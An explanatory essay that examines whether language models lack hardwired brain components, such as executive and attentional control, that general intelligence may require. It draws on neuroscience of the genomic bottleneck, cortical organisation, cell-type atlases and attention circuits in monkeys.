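# Built-in brain components that language models lack, and what they imply for artificial general intelligence

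## The argument and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large amount of text, to predict what comes next. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means training bigger models on more data with more computation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do roughly all the cognitive work that people can. Researchers disagree about whether scaling will lead to it. One argument that it won't comes from the study of the brain. Evolution has equipped the brain with dedicated parts, such as circuits that select what to attend to and circuits that hold a goal against distraction. According to this argument, language models have no such parts, and making the models larger will not supply them.

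A recent version of the argument concerns executive control, the ability to keep behaviour in line with a current goal despite habit or distraction. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave language models the Stroop task, a standard psychological test that involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour (such as "red" in blue ink). The models failed as the lists of words got longer, which the researchers attributed to the models' design. In the abstract of the journal version, reprinted by Neuroscience News, they write that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, "lack an explicit architecture for the executive control of attention". Dolan (2026) went further in a PsyPost report on the study, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, and described such control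 as necessary for AGI.

### Four premises and a conclusion

In full, the argument runs as follows, with C standing for whichever part of the brain is at issue.

1. The brain has a hardwired component C.
2. Language models lack C.
3. Scaling will not produce a functional equivalent of C.
4. General intelligence needs what C does.

So scaling alone will not reach general intelligence.

"Scaling alone" means improving a model by adding computation, data and parameters, but no new kind of component, though some people define it more narrowly or more broadly. The argument has to be made separately for each candidate C. The conclusion follows if the argument succeeds for any one candidate, so failure for one doesn't rule out success for another.

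The conclusion doesn't depend on premise 1. If models lack something that general intelligence requires, and scaling won't supply it, then scaling fails whether or not any brain has it. Facts about the brain serve as evidence for premises 3 and 4. If evolution produced a dedicated circuit for some job, that is some reason to think the job matters (premise 4), and perhaps some reason to think that general-purpose learning doesn't do it unaided (premise 3).

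The inference to premise 3 is the weaker one. Marcus (2018), a psychologist who wants more built-in machinery in AI, points out in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that evolution may build in things an animal could in principle have learned, because learning them would be dangerous. A baby ibex on a cliff is safer with a few built-in habits of movement than with a flexible system that needs many falls to train it. A language model faces no such danger in training. So finding a built-in circuit in a brain doesn't show that learning could never have produced one.

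Patel and colleagues give a version of premise 2, and Dolan gives a version of premise 4. Together, these premises support a conclusion about the models they describe. A conclusion about scaling also requires a defense of premise 3.

### What "hardwired" means

A hardwired, or innate, component is specified by the genome and by development rather than learned from the individual's experience, though later experience may still adjust it. Marcus uses "innate" for what an organism acquires independently of learning. The philosopher Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, adopts much the same minimal definition, although he and Marcus disagree about how much innate structure AI needs.

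Other writers define "innate" differently. The biologist Patrick Bateson counted six meanings of the word in 1991, and in 2006 he and the philosopher Matteo Mameli collected twenty-six proposed definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Bateson worried mainly that people show a trait is innate in one sense and then assume it is innate in another. For example, finding a circuit in newborns doesn't show that experience can't alter it.

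Presence at birth is a poor guide to whether a trait is built in. The changes of puberty are not learned, yet they come a decade or more after birth. Bateson's work on imprinting, by which young birds attach themselves to a parent, showed that even traits that appear very early can be highly sensitive to particular features of the environment.

Heritability is more easily confused with innateness. It measures how far differences between members of a population go along with genetic differences. Having one head is as hardwired as anything about us, but all humans have one, so there are no differences for heritability to measure. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the opposite case. If a community provides all its children with equal schooling, it removes one environmental source of differences in IQ, so the heritability of IQ goes up even though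 nobody's IQ has become more innate.

A trait can also be universal without being built in. Practically everyone believes that water quenches thirst, but everyone had to learn it. Being hard to change is not a reliable sign that a trait is built in either. Phenylketonuria is a genetic disorder in which the body cannot properly break down one amino acid, and the build-up damages the brain, but a special diet from infancy largely prevents the damage. People learn their native accent, yet most adults find it very hard to lose.

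The definition leaves some cases unclear. Male rats need certain groups of spinal cord cells to copulate, and these develop properly only if the mother licks the pup enough. All normal male rats develop them. The pup hasn't learned anything in the ordinary sense, so the trait counts as hardwired here, even though it depends on something outside the animal. Piccinini and Northcott, in *Conceived This Way*, would presumably call it partly acquired, since they treat innateness as a matter of degree: a trait is innate to the extent that its causes lie within the organism at its origin. Either answer works if used consistently, but the discussion breaks down when someone broadens a word's meaning partway through. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, for example, Marcus reports that someone told him in earnest that the structure of the hand was learned.

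This matters for the evidence behind premise 1. Biologists often test whether a trait is innate by raising an animal without some experience and checking whether the trait still appears. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that such an experiment shows only that the animal didn't need that particular experience, and that other experiences may still have mattered. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the field that relied on this method, later agreed.

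### Two ways to lack a component

A system's architecture is its parts and their connections before learning, not the values that learning sets. A separate component is a part with its own structure and job, identifiable before any training. A functional equivalent is a learned mechanism that does the same job as a separate component. The claim that language models lack a brain component can therefore mean either that they have no separate component for its job or that nothing in them does that job.

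Game-playing illustrates the difference between having an ability and having a built-in component for it. DeepMind's programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go using Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on how they turn out. DeepMind's programmers wrote this procedure into the programs, so the programs did not have to learn it. Marcus doubts that people have any such procedure wired in. People still look ahead in games, and he thinks they probably learn to do so, less precisely, by combining more basic abilities. If the human brain has no built-in tree-search module, it doesn't follow that people can't plan their moves.

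Premise 2 is easy to check if it concerns separate components, because we can look at the model's design. If it concerns functional equivalents, testing it takes experiments on the model's behavior or internal workings. The Stroop study draws on both kinds of evidence. The phrase "explicit architecture" describes a missing component, while the models' errors are evidence that nothing in them was doing the job well enough. Even conclusively showing that one model has no functional equivalent leaves open whether a larger model would have one, which is the subject of premise 3.

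### How a language model works

Text first goes through a program that cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's parameters are adjustable numbers that start at random values. There may be hundreds of billions of them. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program looks up which token actually came next and computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 0.25 for the right token gives a penalty of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. An algorithm then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the penalty, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it.

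The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then train the network further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of answers, or problems where a computer can check the solution. No one ever writes rules of grammar or a procedure for staying on task into the network.

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, consists of repeated layers. Inside it each token is a vector, a list of numbers. A layer has two main parts. A feed-forward unit processes each position in the text by itself, and self-attention moves information between positions. For self-attention, the layer multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what sort of information is relevant at that position, the key encodes what sort of information a position has to offer, and the value is the information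 that gets passed along. Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V, one can write the whole operation in a line:

softmax(QK^T/√d)V

The product QK^T contains a score for every pair of positions, which is high where the query and key match. Each query and key has d entries. Longer vectors tend to give larger scores (for random entries, the typical size grows with √d), and dividing by √d corrects for this. Softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output at that position is the weighted average of the values.

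For the three tokens "the", "dog" and "barked", the scaled scores at the position of "barked" might be 2 for "dog", 1 for "barked" itself and 0 for "the". Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "dog" gets most of the weight. If the first entry of the value vector is 10 for "dog", 20 for "barked" and 30 for "the", the first entry of the output is about 14.2. If the scores were twice as large, the weight for "dog" would rise to 0.87, but "the" would still have a small weight because softmax never returns exactly zero.

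Psychologists use "selective attention" to mean giving some signals priority in processing at the expense of others. Attention in a transformer is similar in that its weights sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the rest. But an instruction such as "name the ink colour" enters a transformer as more tokens, which are weighted by the same scores as everything else. The standard design has no separate component that holds the current goal and overrides the scores when they favour the wrong word. So for executive control, premise 2 is true of the standard transformer if the premise is about separate components.

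Designers fix the number of layers, the number of copies of self-attention that run side by side in each layer, the length of the vectors, the self-attention formula, the rule that a position may draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Training sets the numbers in the query, key and value matrices, in the feed-forward units and in the vectors that stand for tokens. Neither designers nor training set the attention weights (the 0.67 for "dog"), because the network computes them afresh for each text. If a transformer contains a functional equivalent of some brain circuit, training must have put it into the learned numbers, because the designers did not specify it.

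### Nativists, empiricists and what both accept

Marcus counts the designers' choices as innate machinery, and complains that the field rarely acknowledges them as such. His complaint is part of an old dispute between nativists and empiricists. Nativists hold that important parts of our knowledge, or of the special machinery for acquiring it, are innate, while empiricists hold that knowledge comes from experience. Plato and Descartes were nativists and Locke was an empiricist. The linguist Noam Chomsky revived nativism in the 1950s and 1960s by arguing that children could not learn grammar from the speech they hear without innate help.

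Marcus applies the dispute to machines by writing cognition as *f(a, r, k, e)*, a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. He grants that nobody can build a learner with *a* at exactly zero. Many generalisations fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs an inductive bias, which makes it favour some of them before it has seen data. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that no single bias is best for every problem. When DeepMind wrote in 2017 that its Go program had started "tabula rasa", Marcus replied that tree search, the rules of the game and the layout of the board were all there from the start.

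Buckner thinks Marcus is arguing against a position almost nobody held. Locke's blank slate was a mind without ideas, but he assumed that people are born with faculties, such as memory, for working on ideas once they have them. Even the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour through conditioning, needed reflexes, drives and senses to get started. The empiricist philosopher W. V. Quine described them as "knowingly and cheerfully" up to the neck in innate mechanisms. Marcus concedes in turn that much of what he takes to be innate consists of mechanisms for learning.

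Buckner sees the remaining dispute as being about how specialised the innate part is. A module that responds only to flies and only flicks out the tongue is domain-specific, while a memory store that can hold any experience is domain-general. As a moderate empiricist, he accepts built-in domain-general faculties, including perception, memory, imagination and attention, but rejects built-in concepts and knowledge. By this test, an empiricist can accept tree search if it would work equally well in many other domains, but settings tuned in advance to the game of Go are more suspect.

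Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, draws nearly the same distinction, defining a nativist system as one that starts with domain-specific features and an empiricist system as one that starts with only domain-general ones. He then separates two questions that people often confuse, whether nativism is the only possible route to human-level AI and whether it is the most practical one. His answer to the first is a clear no. The usual argument that nativism is necessary follows Chomsky's claim that children hear too little speech to work out grammar unaided, but AI systems often have far more data than any child. On the second question, he sees a trade-off between building machinery in directly and letting a system learn or evolve it, but he judges that the past decade favours learning from large amounts of data and computation.

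Long's point about data is a good objection to concluding that machines need something built in just because children do. It bears on premise 3 but not premise 4, since a system might have to do what C does and still be able to learn how.

Nativists differ widely on how much structure is innate. Marcus once proposed ten innate elements for AI, including representations of objects and of causality, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate. LeCun's own best-known contribution, the convolutional network, has a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Cain recounts in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that, among developmental psychologists, Susan Carey argues for three innate systems of core knowledge and Elizabeth Spelke for six, and that both leave a great deal to learning. The philosophers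 Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis have sketched a list of nearly thirty entries, including disease and kinship.

So the choice of C affects who would oppose the four-premise argument. If C is built-in knowledge of physical objects, the argument is a nativist one and Buckner would resist it. If C is executive control, it applies to any subject matter and is among the general faculties that his empiricism allows. He calls it an empirical discovery that networks need features such as distinct memory systems and attentional control to act flexibly in challenging environments, and he recommends building networks from several modules with different jobs. The natural opponent of this version would be someone more radical, who expects general intelligence to arise from data and computation once people stop programming human knowledge into machines. Buckner finds that view in a popular reading of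 "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, but doubts that Sutton meant it.

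## How much of the brain is fixed before experience

### What a small genome can specify

Premise 1 is that the brain has some hardwired component, and whatever is hardwired has to come from the genome. The human genome holds only 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes, because it has about 3.1 billion base pairs and each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits.

The genome is far too small to hold a full description of the brain's wiring. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected by roughly 10^14 synapses. It takes about 36 bits to pick one neuron out of 86 billion, so listing the target of every synapse would take 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or 450 terabytes. That is nearly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even without the strength of each connection.

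Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that even the wiring of the cortex alone, the folded outer sheet of the brain, would take about 260 terabytes to store. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to specify all of its wiring. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. Its wiring is in fact largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

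The human genome must therefore encode rules for growing a brain, and these rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Other rules use molecules on the surface of cells, so that a growing fibre attaches to cells with one marker and passes the rest.

Such rules leave a lot of detail to chance. *The Genomic Code* (2024) likens the genome to a generative model, a program that stores a compressed description of a kind of thing and produces a slightly different example each time it runs. If that's right, two brains grown from the same genome will differ in their individual connections before either has any experience. Some differences between identical twins would then be neither genetic nor learned.

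Much of the brain could still be innate, even though the genome could hold less than a thousandth of one percent of the wiring list. Listing every connection individually would take 450 terabytes, but a component can be hardwired without each of its connections being fixed. A few hundred lines of code are enough to define a transformer with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the genome's 0.8 gigabytes would hold millions of lines. Even if only a small part of the genome concerns the brain, that part could specify many dedicated circuits. We can infer from the arithmetic what form innate structure must take, but almost nothing about how much of it there is.

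Zador argues that much of the brain is fixed before experience. In his view, most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and animals learn quickly because their brains start out highly structured. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice provide better evidence. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups reared by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Lehrman's objection applies here too, since fostering removes only what the biological parents would have provided, but it is hard to see how else a mouse could learn to dig its own species' burrow.

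Zador also gives an evolutionary reason for innate abilities. If two species end up equally good as adults, one that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, because more of its young survive. But in a fast-changing environment, the species that learns more may do better as adults. A fruit-eating animal, for example, can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador acknowledges that humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, so spiders and colts are weak evidence about us.

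Innate and learned parts can also belong to a single mechanism. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, that fire when a rat is in a particular location. They form a map the first time pups explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps seems to be innate. But what the map contains depends on the surroundings, and a new map forms whenever the rat enters a new environment. A defender of premise 1 needs a similar mechanism for attention or executive control, with a built-in circuit whose content comes from experience.

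### Networks grown from a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, used two artificial neural networks to test whether a small set of rules could encode a useful ability. The large network performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a much smaller one represents the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ones and zeros, which represents the molecular markers on a real cell. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. It can generate all of the large network's connections, even though it has far fewer parameters than there are connections.

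The researchers first train the large network on the task for a short time. They then train the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as it can, and use its approximation as the starting point for the next round. They ran 500 rounds for the digits. They wanted to know how well the large network performs with the connection strengths the small one produces, before any further training, which corresponds to an animal's ability at birth.

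The digit network had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A "genome" of 1,973 parameters, 322 times smaller, produced a network that started at 94%, compared with 10% for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, the network still started at 79%. On colour photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats and airplanes, a network with 92-fold compression started at 76%, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, a network could play almost perfectly from the start even at about 3,500-fold compression.

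On the photographs, the head start gave the networks higher initial accuracy but didn't make them learn faster. They improved along the same curve as networks that started from random values. Zador suggested in 2019 that a bottleneck would favour general-purpose wiring, which should help with new tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Starting from the digit genome slightly slowed a network that had to learn to recognise clothing. When the researchers reused only the first layer of the photograph network for reading house numbers, the genome-generated version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a directly copied layer. But reusing the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

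The most striking benefit appeared when a simulated cheetah had to learn to run. Ordinary training often led it to tumble on its head or glide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Cheetahs controlled by networks from the small genome ran conventionally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%.

So abilities can pass through a narrow bottleneck, but premise 1 is about components. The researchers fixed the large network's layers in advance and the genome only set the values inside them, so the simulations don't show how a genome could produce a separate part. Real genomes do lay out parts, and *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) cites axon guidance, the process that steers growing nerve fibres to their destinations, as one of the mechanisms that give the embryo's nervous system a modular scaffold.

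The simulated compression also falls far short of the 600,000-fold compression that the brain would need. In principle the gap could close, since the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons (adding one binary digit to a label doubles the number of cells it can distinguish). But a brain-sized network built from such a tiny genome might not perform well. Unlike evolution, the procedure also wrote whatever the large network learned directly back into the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the genome encodes a probability distribution for each connection instead of a fixed value, which is closer to real development, where chance plays a part.

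### Is the cortex one repeated circuit?

The cortex handles most of our complex cognition, and on one popular view, very little of its structure is innate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the cortex at the start of life to an untrained neural network, which could equally well learn to drive a car or to produce language.

This view owes a lot to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, and found that neurons in the same vertical column respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In 1978 he proposed that the whole neocortex is made of such columns, repeated, that they all perform basically the same operation, and that areas do different jobs because they have different inputs and outputs. A repeated column would also take little information to encode in the genome. Zador mentions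 the same idea as a "canonical" microcircuit, and notes that visual and auditory cortex are wired quite similarly.

If Mountcastle was right, auditory cortex should be able to handle vision, provided it gets visual input early enough. Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this in newborn ferrets. They destroyed the usual targets of nerve fibres from the eye and cut off sound input to the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals to auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as neurons in visual cortex do.

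The ferrets could also use what these neurons detected. In a study published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur trained ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. They then showed the ferrets lights that only the rewired hemisphere could detect. The ferrets mostly went to the spout for light, even though the signal had reached them through auditory cortex.

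Blindness is a natural experiment in how the visual cortex develops without sight. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that reading Braille activates the primary visual cortex of people who have been blind since early in life. That activity could have been a side effect, so Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic pulses, and the blind readers made more mistakes. The same pulses did not impair sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. Marina Bedny and colleagues later found that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond to the structure and meaning of sentences, although this cortex normally processes visual features such as edges.

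The rewired ferrets did not see normally, though. Their auditory cortex developed a less orderly map of line orientations than visual cortex does, and their vision through it was less sharp. Part of this may reflect the built-in layout of auditory cortex, and part may arise outside the cortex, because the fibres that grew into the auditory relay were mainly of a kind that carries coarse visual detail. As for blindness, Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that in many famous cases of cortical "reorganisation", an area strengthens inputs it already had rather than taking on a new function.

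These experiments have a more basic problem as evidence that little is innate. They show that unusual input can change what a brain area does, but not that areas start out alike, because a hardwired circuit may also be able to change.

Areas of the cortex look different under the microscope. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann used differences in the thickness and density of the cell layers to divide the human cortex into more than forty areas, and researchers still use many of his area numbers. The modern Julich-Brain atlas uses software that measures how densely cells are packed from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter, and marks a border where the pattern changes abruptly. Its maps combine measurements from several brains because the borders vary from person to person.

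In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023) used genetic methods to compare eight areas of human cortex and found the same 24 broad groups of cells in all of them. But the proportions of the excitatory groups, the neurons that make others more likely to fire, varied markedly between areas, in ways that reflected each area's connections to the rest of the brain. Some excitatory types appeared only in primary visual cortex, in the layer that receives visual input.

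All this evidence comes from adult brains, where experience might have produced the differences. Experiments on embryos suggest that the broad layout forms before experience. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of a growth signal to the back of the cortex in mouse embryos, and the mice developed a partial second copy of the area that maps the whiskers. In 2000 Matthijs Verhage and colleagues studied mice that lacked a protein neurons need to release their chemical signals. The neurons could not signal across synapses, yet the brain still formed its normal layers, fibre pathways and synapses. The neurons then degenerated and the mice died at birth, so the brain seems to need this signalling to maintain its basic parts but not to form them.

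The case for uniformity is therefore strongest for the local circuit and much weaker for the long-range connections. This matters for the candidates in the four-premise argument because a mechanism that lets a current goal override a habit could depend mainly on which areas send signals to which others. Finding the same column everywhere wouldn't rule out a hardwired mechanism of that kind.

### Counting cell types

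Researchers can now compare regions across the whole brain, not just within the cortex. They measure which genes are active in individual cells, and a program groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, each a candidate cell type. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorts about 4 million cells from mouse brains into 5,322 clusters this way.

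The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters, though one might expect most of the variety to be in the cortex. The hypothalamus is a small region that regulates hunger and temperature, among other things, and the midbrain and hindbrain include the brainstem, which controls functions such as breathing. The human brain shows a similar pattern. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*, based on more than three million cell nuclei from three donors, records 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, with high diversity among midbrain and hindbrain neurons. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) quotes Kimberly Siletti, who worked on the human atlas, as being "a bit surprised."

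*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers an explanation that divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, runs general-purpose learning algorithms, so it can grow by making more copies of the same few cell types. The steering subsystem (the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum) supplies the brain's rewards, on this theory, and handles innate drives and reactions, each of which needs its own circuit. Even swallowing uses dozens of muscles in a precise order, coordinated with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway.

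Chen and Macosko express the difference between the learning and steering subsystems as a power law. If a region has N neurons of T types, then T = aN^b, where a is a constant and b is the slope of the line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if b were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if b were 1.2. They describe the relationship as sublinear (b below 1) for the learning subsystem and superlinear (b above 1) for the steering subsystem.

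The contrast between the two subsystems is more informative than the exact exponents, which partly depend on where people draw the boundaries of regions. Merging two equally large regions that have no cell types in common doubles both the neurons and the types, which gives an exponent of 1. Merging two patches of cortex with the same types doubles only the neurons, which gives an exponent of 0. A superlinear trend also can't go on forever, since there would eventually be more types than neurons.

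Innate circuits may need their own cell types, which the computational neuroscientist Patrick Mineault used to lean towards seeing as a mere "implementation detail". If the genome directs connections with molecular markers, it can give a group of neurons special wiring only when something distinguishes that group from its neighbours. A learning circuit can start with much more generic connections and let experience adjust them. *C. elegans* fits this explanation, since its wiring is almost entirely innate and anatomists sort its 302 neurons into 118 classes.

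A large number of cell types is some evidence of hardwiring, but the counts are uncertain. Yao and colleagues warn that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type". Chen and Macosko describe the types in the hypothalamus and brainstem as highly distinct, but Yao and colleagues found that clusters there differ in fewer genes than clusters in the cortex and cerebellum do. A stricter standard for what counts as a separate type would presumably merge more of the hypothalamus and brainstem clusters, narrowing the gap in the number of types between those regions and the cortex and cerebellum.

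Yao and colleagues also found more clusters in individual areas of cortex than in many of the small nuclei that make up the hypothalamus and brainstem. Those two regions have high totals because their many nuclei contain different clusters, so how diverse a region looks depends on the scale of the comparison. Also in mice, *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* found that white matter, which consists largely of nerve fibres running between regions, contained 61% of the diversity of the entire cerebral cortex.

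Some errors, though, could work against Chen and Macosko by making the difference look smaller than it is. Large neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain are especially easy to damage when researchers separate the cells, so the mouse atlas may have missed some types there. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covers only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

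Even a perfect count of cell types would show only how many kinds of neuron the genome specifies, not how much of the wiring. The cerebellum has few cell types for its enormous number of neurons, yet development connects them in a highly regular pattern. Transformers are similar in that they repeat the same kind of layer. Chen and Macosko themselves say that the genome sets the learning subsystem's algorithms.

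Their finding also weakens a simple version of the argument from missing parts. They think evolution expanded general intelligence mostly by copying a few modules, with some tuning, rather than by inventing new ones. Their main example is the rapid growth of the human cortex over the past six million years, which looks a lot like scaling. But evolution was copying modules that already worked, inside a brain that already had its older circuits. If one of those modules or circuits does something a language model can't, evolution's success doesn't show that making more copies of the language model's own layers would have the same result.

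Researchers can learn little from cell types about how much of executive control is fixed before experience. Neuroscientists usually attribute executive control to the prefrontal cortex and its loops through the striatum, both of which are on the low-diversity side of Chen and Macosko's division. It is therefore unlikely to depend on a collection of special-purpose cells like the ones for swallowing. It could still depend on a hardwired pattern of connections between ordinary cortical and striatal cells, but researchers would have to trace the circuits to find one.

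## Brain circuits that select what to attend to

Neuroscientists have traced one such circuit in detail, mostly by recording from and silencing neurons in monkeys. This circuit controls selective attention, which gives some signals priority over others. Attention often moves with the eyes, but it can also move while the eyes stay still. A low-ranking macaque may avoid looking a dominant male in the eye while still watching him for signs of aggression. Psychologists call this covert attention, and many experiments rely on it because it separates selecting something from looking at it.

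### Posner's three networks

The psychologist Michael Posner divides attention into three partly independent networks. The alerting network keeps the brain ready to respond, the orienting network selects a place or an object, and the executive network resolves conflicts between possible responses.

Orienting works much the same way in quite different mammals. Researchers test it by flashing a cue on one side of a screen and timing the response to a target that appears either there or on the other side. *The Evolution and Future Development of Attention Networks* (Posner, 2023) compares results from four species. People responded in 380 milliseconds when the target appeared where the cue had been, and in 410 milliseconds when it appeared on the other side. Rats and mice were also 30 milliseconds faster when the target appeared on the cued side, and monkeys were 25 milliseconds faster.

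The executive network differs far more between species. In a flanker task, the subject must respond to a central symbol and ignore neighbouring symbols that may call for a different response. When the neighbours conflict with the centre, monkeys make errors on about 20% of trials, even after a lot of practice. Six-year-old children do about as badly, at 24%, but seven-year-olds make errors on only 6% of trials.

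A mouse orients its attention about as well as a person does on the cueing test, so this ability can't be what makes people more intelligent than mice. General intelligence could still require it, which would be enough for premise 4 to be true.

### How the brain selects one thing

Suppose a monkey is staring at the centre of a screen, with a patch of moving dots on each side. A cue has shown that only the left patch matters, and the monkey earns juice by reporting when those dots change direction.

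Signals from the eye reach the superior colliculus, a layered structure on the roof of the midbrain. Its neurons form a map of the visual field, with neighbouring neurons responding to neighbouring places. According to *Implicit Selective Attention* (Esposito, Palermo and colleagues, 2023), the upper layers contain a saliency map, which registers how much each place stands out in brightness, colour or motion. If the dots on the right are brighter, the right side stands out more on this map.

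To attend to the left patch, the brain has to use the cue. Much of this happens in two areas of cortex, the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, and the lateral intraparietal area in the parietal lobe. They combine how much each stimulus stands out with what the animal is trying to do, forming what researchers call a priority map, and send the result to the deeper layers of the colliculus. Past rewards also affect this map. The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help select actions, store the long-term value of familiar objects, so an object that used to bring juice can attract attention even when it no longer matters.

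Activity at different places on the map then competes. The best evidence on how this works comes from birds, where one group of midbrain cells boosts activity at particular places on the map and another inhibits activity across it. As a result, some neurons act like switches and respond only to the strongest stimulus. *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention* (Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon, 2013) suggests that a similar mechanism could operate in primates, but treats this as an open question.

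Once the brain has selected the left patch, it could strengthen the signals from that patch by raising the gain of the neurons involved, so that they respond more to the same stimulus. A neuron that fires 50 times a second when the monkey ignores the dots might fire 55 times when the monkey attends to them. Alternatively, the brain could leave the signals as they are and change which of them guide the decision.

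The thalamus relays signals to the cortex, so it is an obvious place to adjust their gain. One part of it, the pulvinar, receives signals from the colliculus and passes them to visual and parietal cortex. Another part, the thalamic reticular nucleus, is a sheet of inhibitory cells surrounding the main body of the thalamus. *Functional Diversity of Thalamic Reticular Subnetworks* (Crabtree, 2018) describes how these cells receive branches of the fibres running between thalamus and cortex, and send back signals that lower the gain of the thalamic relay.

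In 1984 Francis Crick proposed that the reticular nucleus controls a "searchlight" of attention. Its connections preserve the layout of the visual field, so it could let signals from one place through more strongly than signals from the rest. Recordings from monkeys later gave the idea some support. Activity in the reticular nucleus changed with attention, and a complementary change followed in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay from the eye to visual cortex. But *Spatial Attention Weakly Modulates Visual Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (Alitto, Johnson and Usrey, 2025) found only a weak effect of attention on this relay in two macaques. A searchlight could still work through other parts of the thalamus, but it probably has little effect on signals travelling from the eye to the cortex.

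### Silencing parts of the circuit

Researchers test whether attention needs the colliculus by injecting it with muscimol, a drug that imitates the brain's main inhibitory chemical and temporarily silences nearby neurons. The colliculus is laid out as a map of the visual field, so each injection affects only one part of the field, and the rest serves as a comparison.

Krauzlis and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys had to follow one of two moving targets with their eyes. Silencing the colliculus affected part of the visual field. When the correct target started in that part, silencing reduced the monkeys' success rate from 66% to 15%. When the distractor started there, the success rate rose from 71% to 96%. Silencing had biased the monkeys' selection against whatever was in the affected region.

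Blindness in that region would have much the same effect, so a further experiment was needed to rule it out. In 2010 Lovejoy and Krauzlis trained monkeys to judge the direction of a brief pulse of motion in a cued patch while a second patch showed irrelevant motion. When the cued patch was in the affected region, the monkeys tended to report the direction of the irrelevant motion instead. With only one patch on the screen, they did nearly as well as before the injection. So they could still see motion in the affected region, but had trouble using it when other motion competed with it.

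Electrically stimulating the colliculus has the opposite effect. A current too weak to move the eyes helps monkeys detect changes at the matching place in the visual field about as much as a cue does. Cats with damage to the visual or parietal cortex on one side often ignore objects in half of the visual field, and silencing the colliculus on the other side usually relieves the problem, which suggests that the two sides of the brain compete.

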